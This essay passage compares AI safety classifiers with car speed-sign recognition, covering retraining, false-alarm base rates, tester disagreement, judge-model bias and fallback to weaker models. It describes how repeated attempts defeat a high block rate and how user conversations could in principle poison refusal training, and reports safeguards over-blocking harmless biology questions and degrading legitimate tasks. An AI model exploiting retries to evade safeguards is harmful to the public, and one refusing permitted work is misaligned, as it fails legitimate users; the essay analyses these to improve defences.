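Just as a map becomes wrong when an authority changes a speed limit, a safeguard can become outdated when a company releases a new model, because activation patterns differ between models. OpenAI therefore trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model.

The rules may also need revision. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company spent several weeks rewriting the rules for its biology classifier, consulting experts and retraining the classifier on new examples.

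New attacks require updates too. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier blocked one known technique in over 99% of cases. That is a good result, but it doesn't show how well the classifier will block techniques the company hasn't seen yet.

AI companies have an advantage over carmakers because their safeguards run on their own servers. An update can reach every user at once, while a car may go a year without a new map.

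The comparison with poisoned maps is more speculative, because it is inferred from how the models are trained and not from a reported attack. OpenAI uses some real conversations to train its models to refuse, so users could in principle influence that training, much as cars that misread a sign can change a fleet-built map. However, a company can inspect the examples before it uses them.

Errors can also spread without an attacker, as in a fleet-built map. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on labels from another classifier, so it could have learned that classifier's mistakes.

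### When false alarms become too common

Drivers tired of wrong speed warnings can switch them off. A chatbot's users can't switch off its safeguards, but they can move to another product, and the company can relax the checks.

Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. It expected this to frustrate people with legitimate questions, but the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 93.18% to 55.56% in independent testing affected by the safeguards. In August, Anthropic itself narrowed the biology classifier, which cut the number of biology questions it diverted by about 85%.

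False alarms are hard to avoid because harmful requests are rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a check catches 94% of those, and it wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These are the results for a million conversations, with a lower false-alarm rate for comparison:

| False-alarm rate | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
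| 1% | 94 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 94 | 500 | 16% |

A check with the higher rate can help a company choose conversations for closer review, but blocking every conversation it flags would annoy about 10,000 people to stop 94.

A safeguard that catches more harmful requests often refuses more harmless ones too, as GPT-6 Astra did in SecureBio's test. Better classifiers can reduce this trade-off. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in computer security for Fable 5.1, but reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch.

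### No official record of what is harmful

A tester can check whether a car displayed the right limit by looking at the sign or finding the legal order. No such record shows whether a request to an AI model is harmful, and the same question can come from a doctor or an attacker. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from. Researchers also developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic parts of snake venom.

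Testers can therefore reach very different results for the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of OpenAI's severe biology prompts, but SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that it refused only 66% of high-risk prompts. The prompts were different, and the two organisations probably also disagree about what a model should refuse. SecureBio says the best models in its test refuse over 90%, through both their own training and the checks around them.

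Without an outside record, companies often use one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge tends to overrate less accurate models, because it marks their wrong answers as right whenever it makes the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues measured Claude's self-assessment against a stronger classifier. If both miss the same harmful conversations, the 78% figure leaves those conversations out, and the true share caught is lower than 78%.

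Experts can label a set of conversations by hand as a more independent check. But they still have to apply somebody's policy, whereas a council's order sets the speed limit.

### Repeated attempts and safe fallbacks

A safeguard's block rate means little without the number of attempts an attacker can make. Someone attacking an AI model with text can try again from anywhere with almost no effort or expense, unlike someone who alters a road sign. If a safeguard stops 99.9% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is 63%. If the company closes the account after 20 attempts, the chance falls to 2%.

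An AI company can also monitor requests for repeated attempts to get past its safeguards and retrain its classifiers on the ones it detects, while a carmaker may never learn that someone put tape on a sign.

A car that is unsure of a speed limit can keep to the lower one or ask the driver. Similarly, a language model can refuse a question or pass it to a less capable model. Anthropic chose the second option when it launched Fable 5, and said its safeguards were triggered in less than 5% of sessions. Falling back is in one respect easier for a language model, because a car always needs some speed and can cause a crash by slowing down suddenly.

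The safeguards' drawbacks mainly affect people with harmless requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that, on a test of practical tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% for those its safeguards diverted to an older model. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the safeguards may not explain the whole difference.

A chatbot also has no equivalent of the supervising driver. A driver asked to confirm a limit of 85 normally wants the correct speed, but a chatbot user asked to confirm a dangerous request may be the attacker. Programs for vetted researchers partly fill this gap, because the company checks who people are before giving them access.
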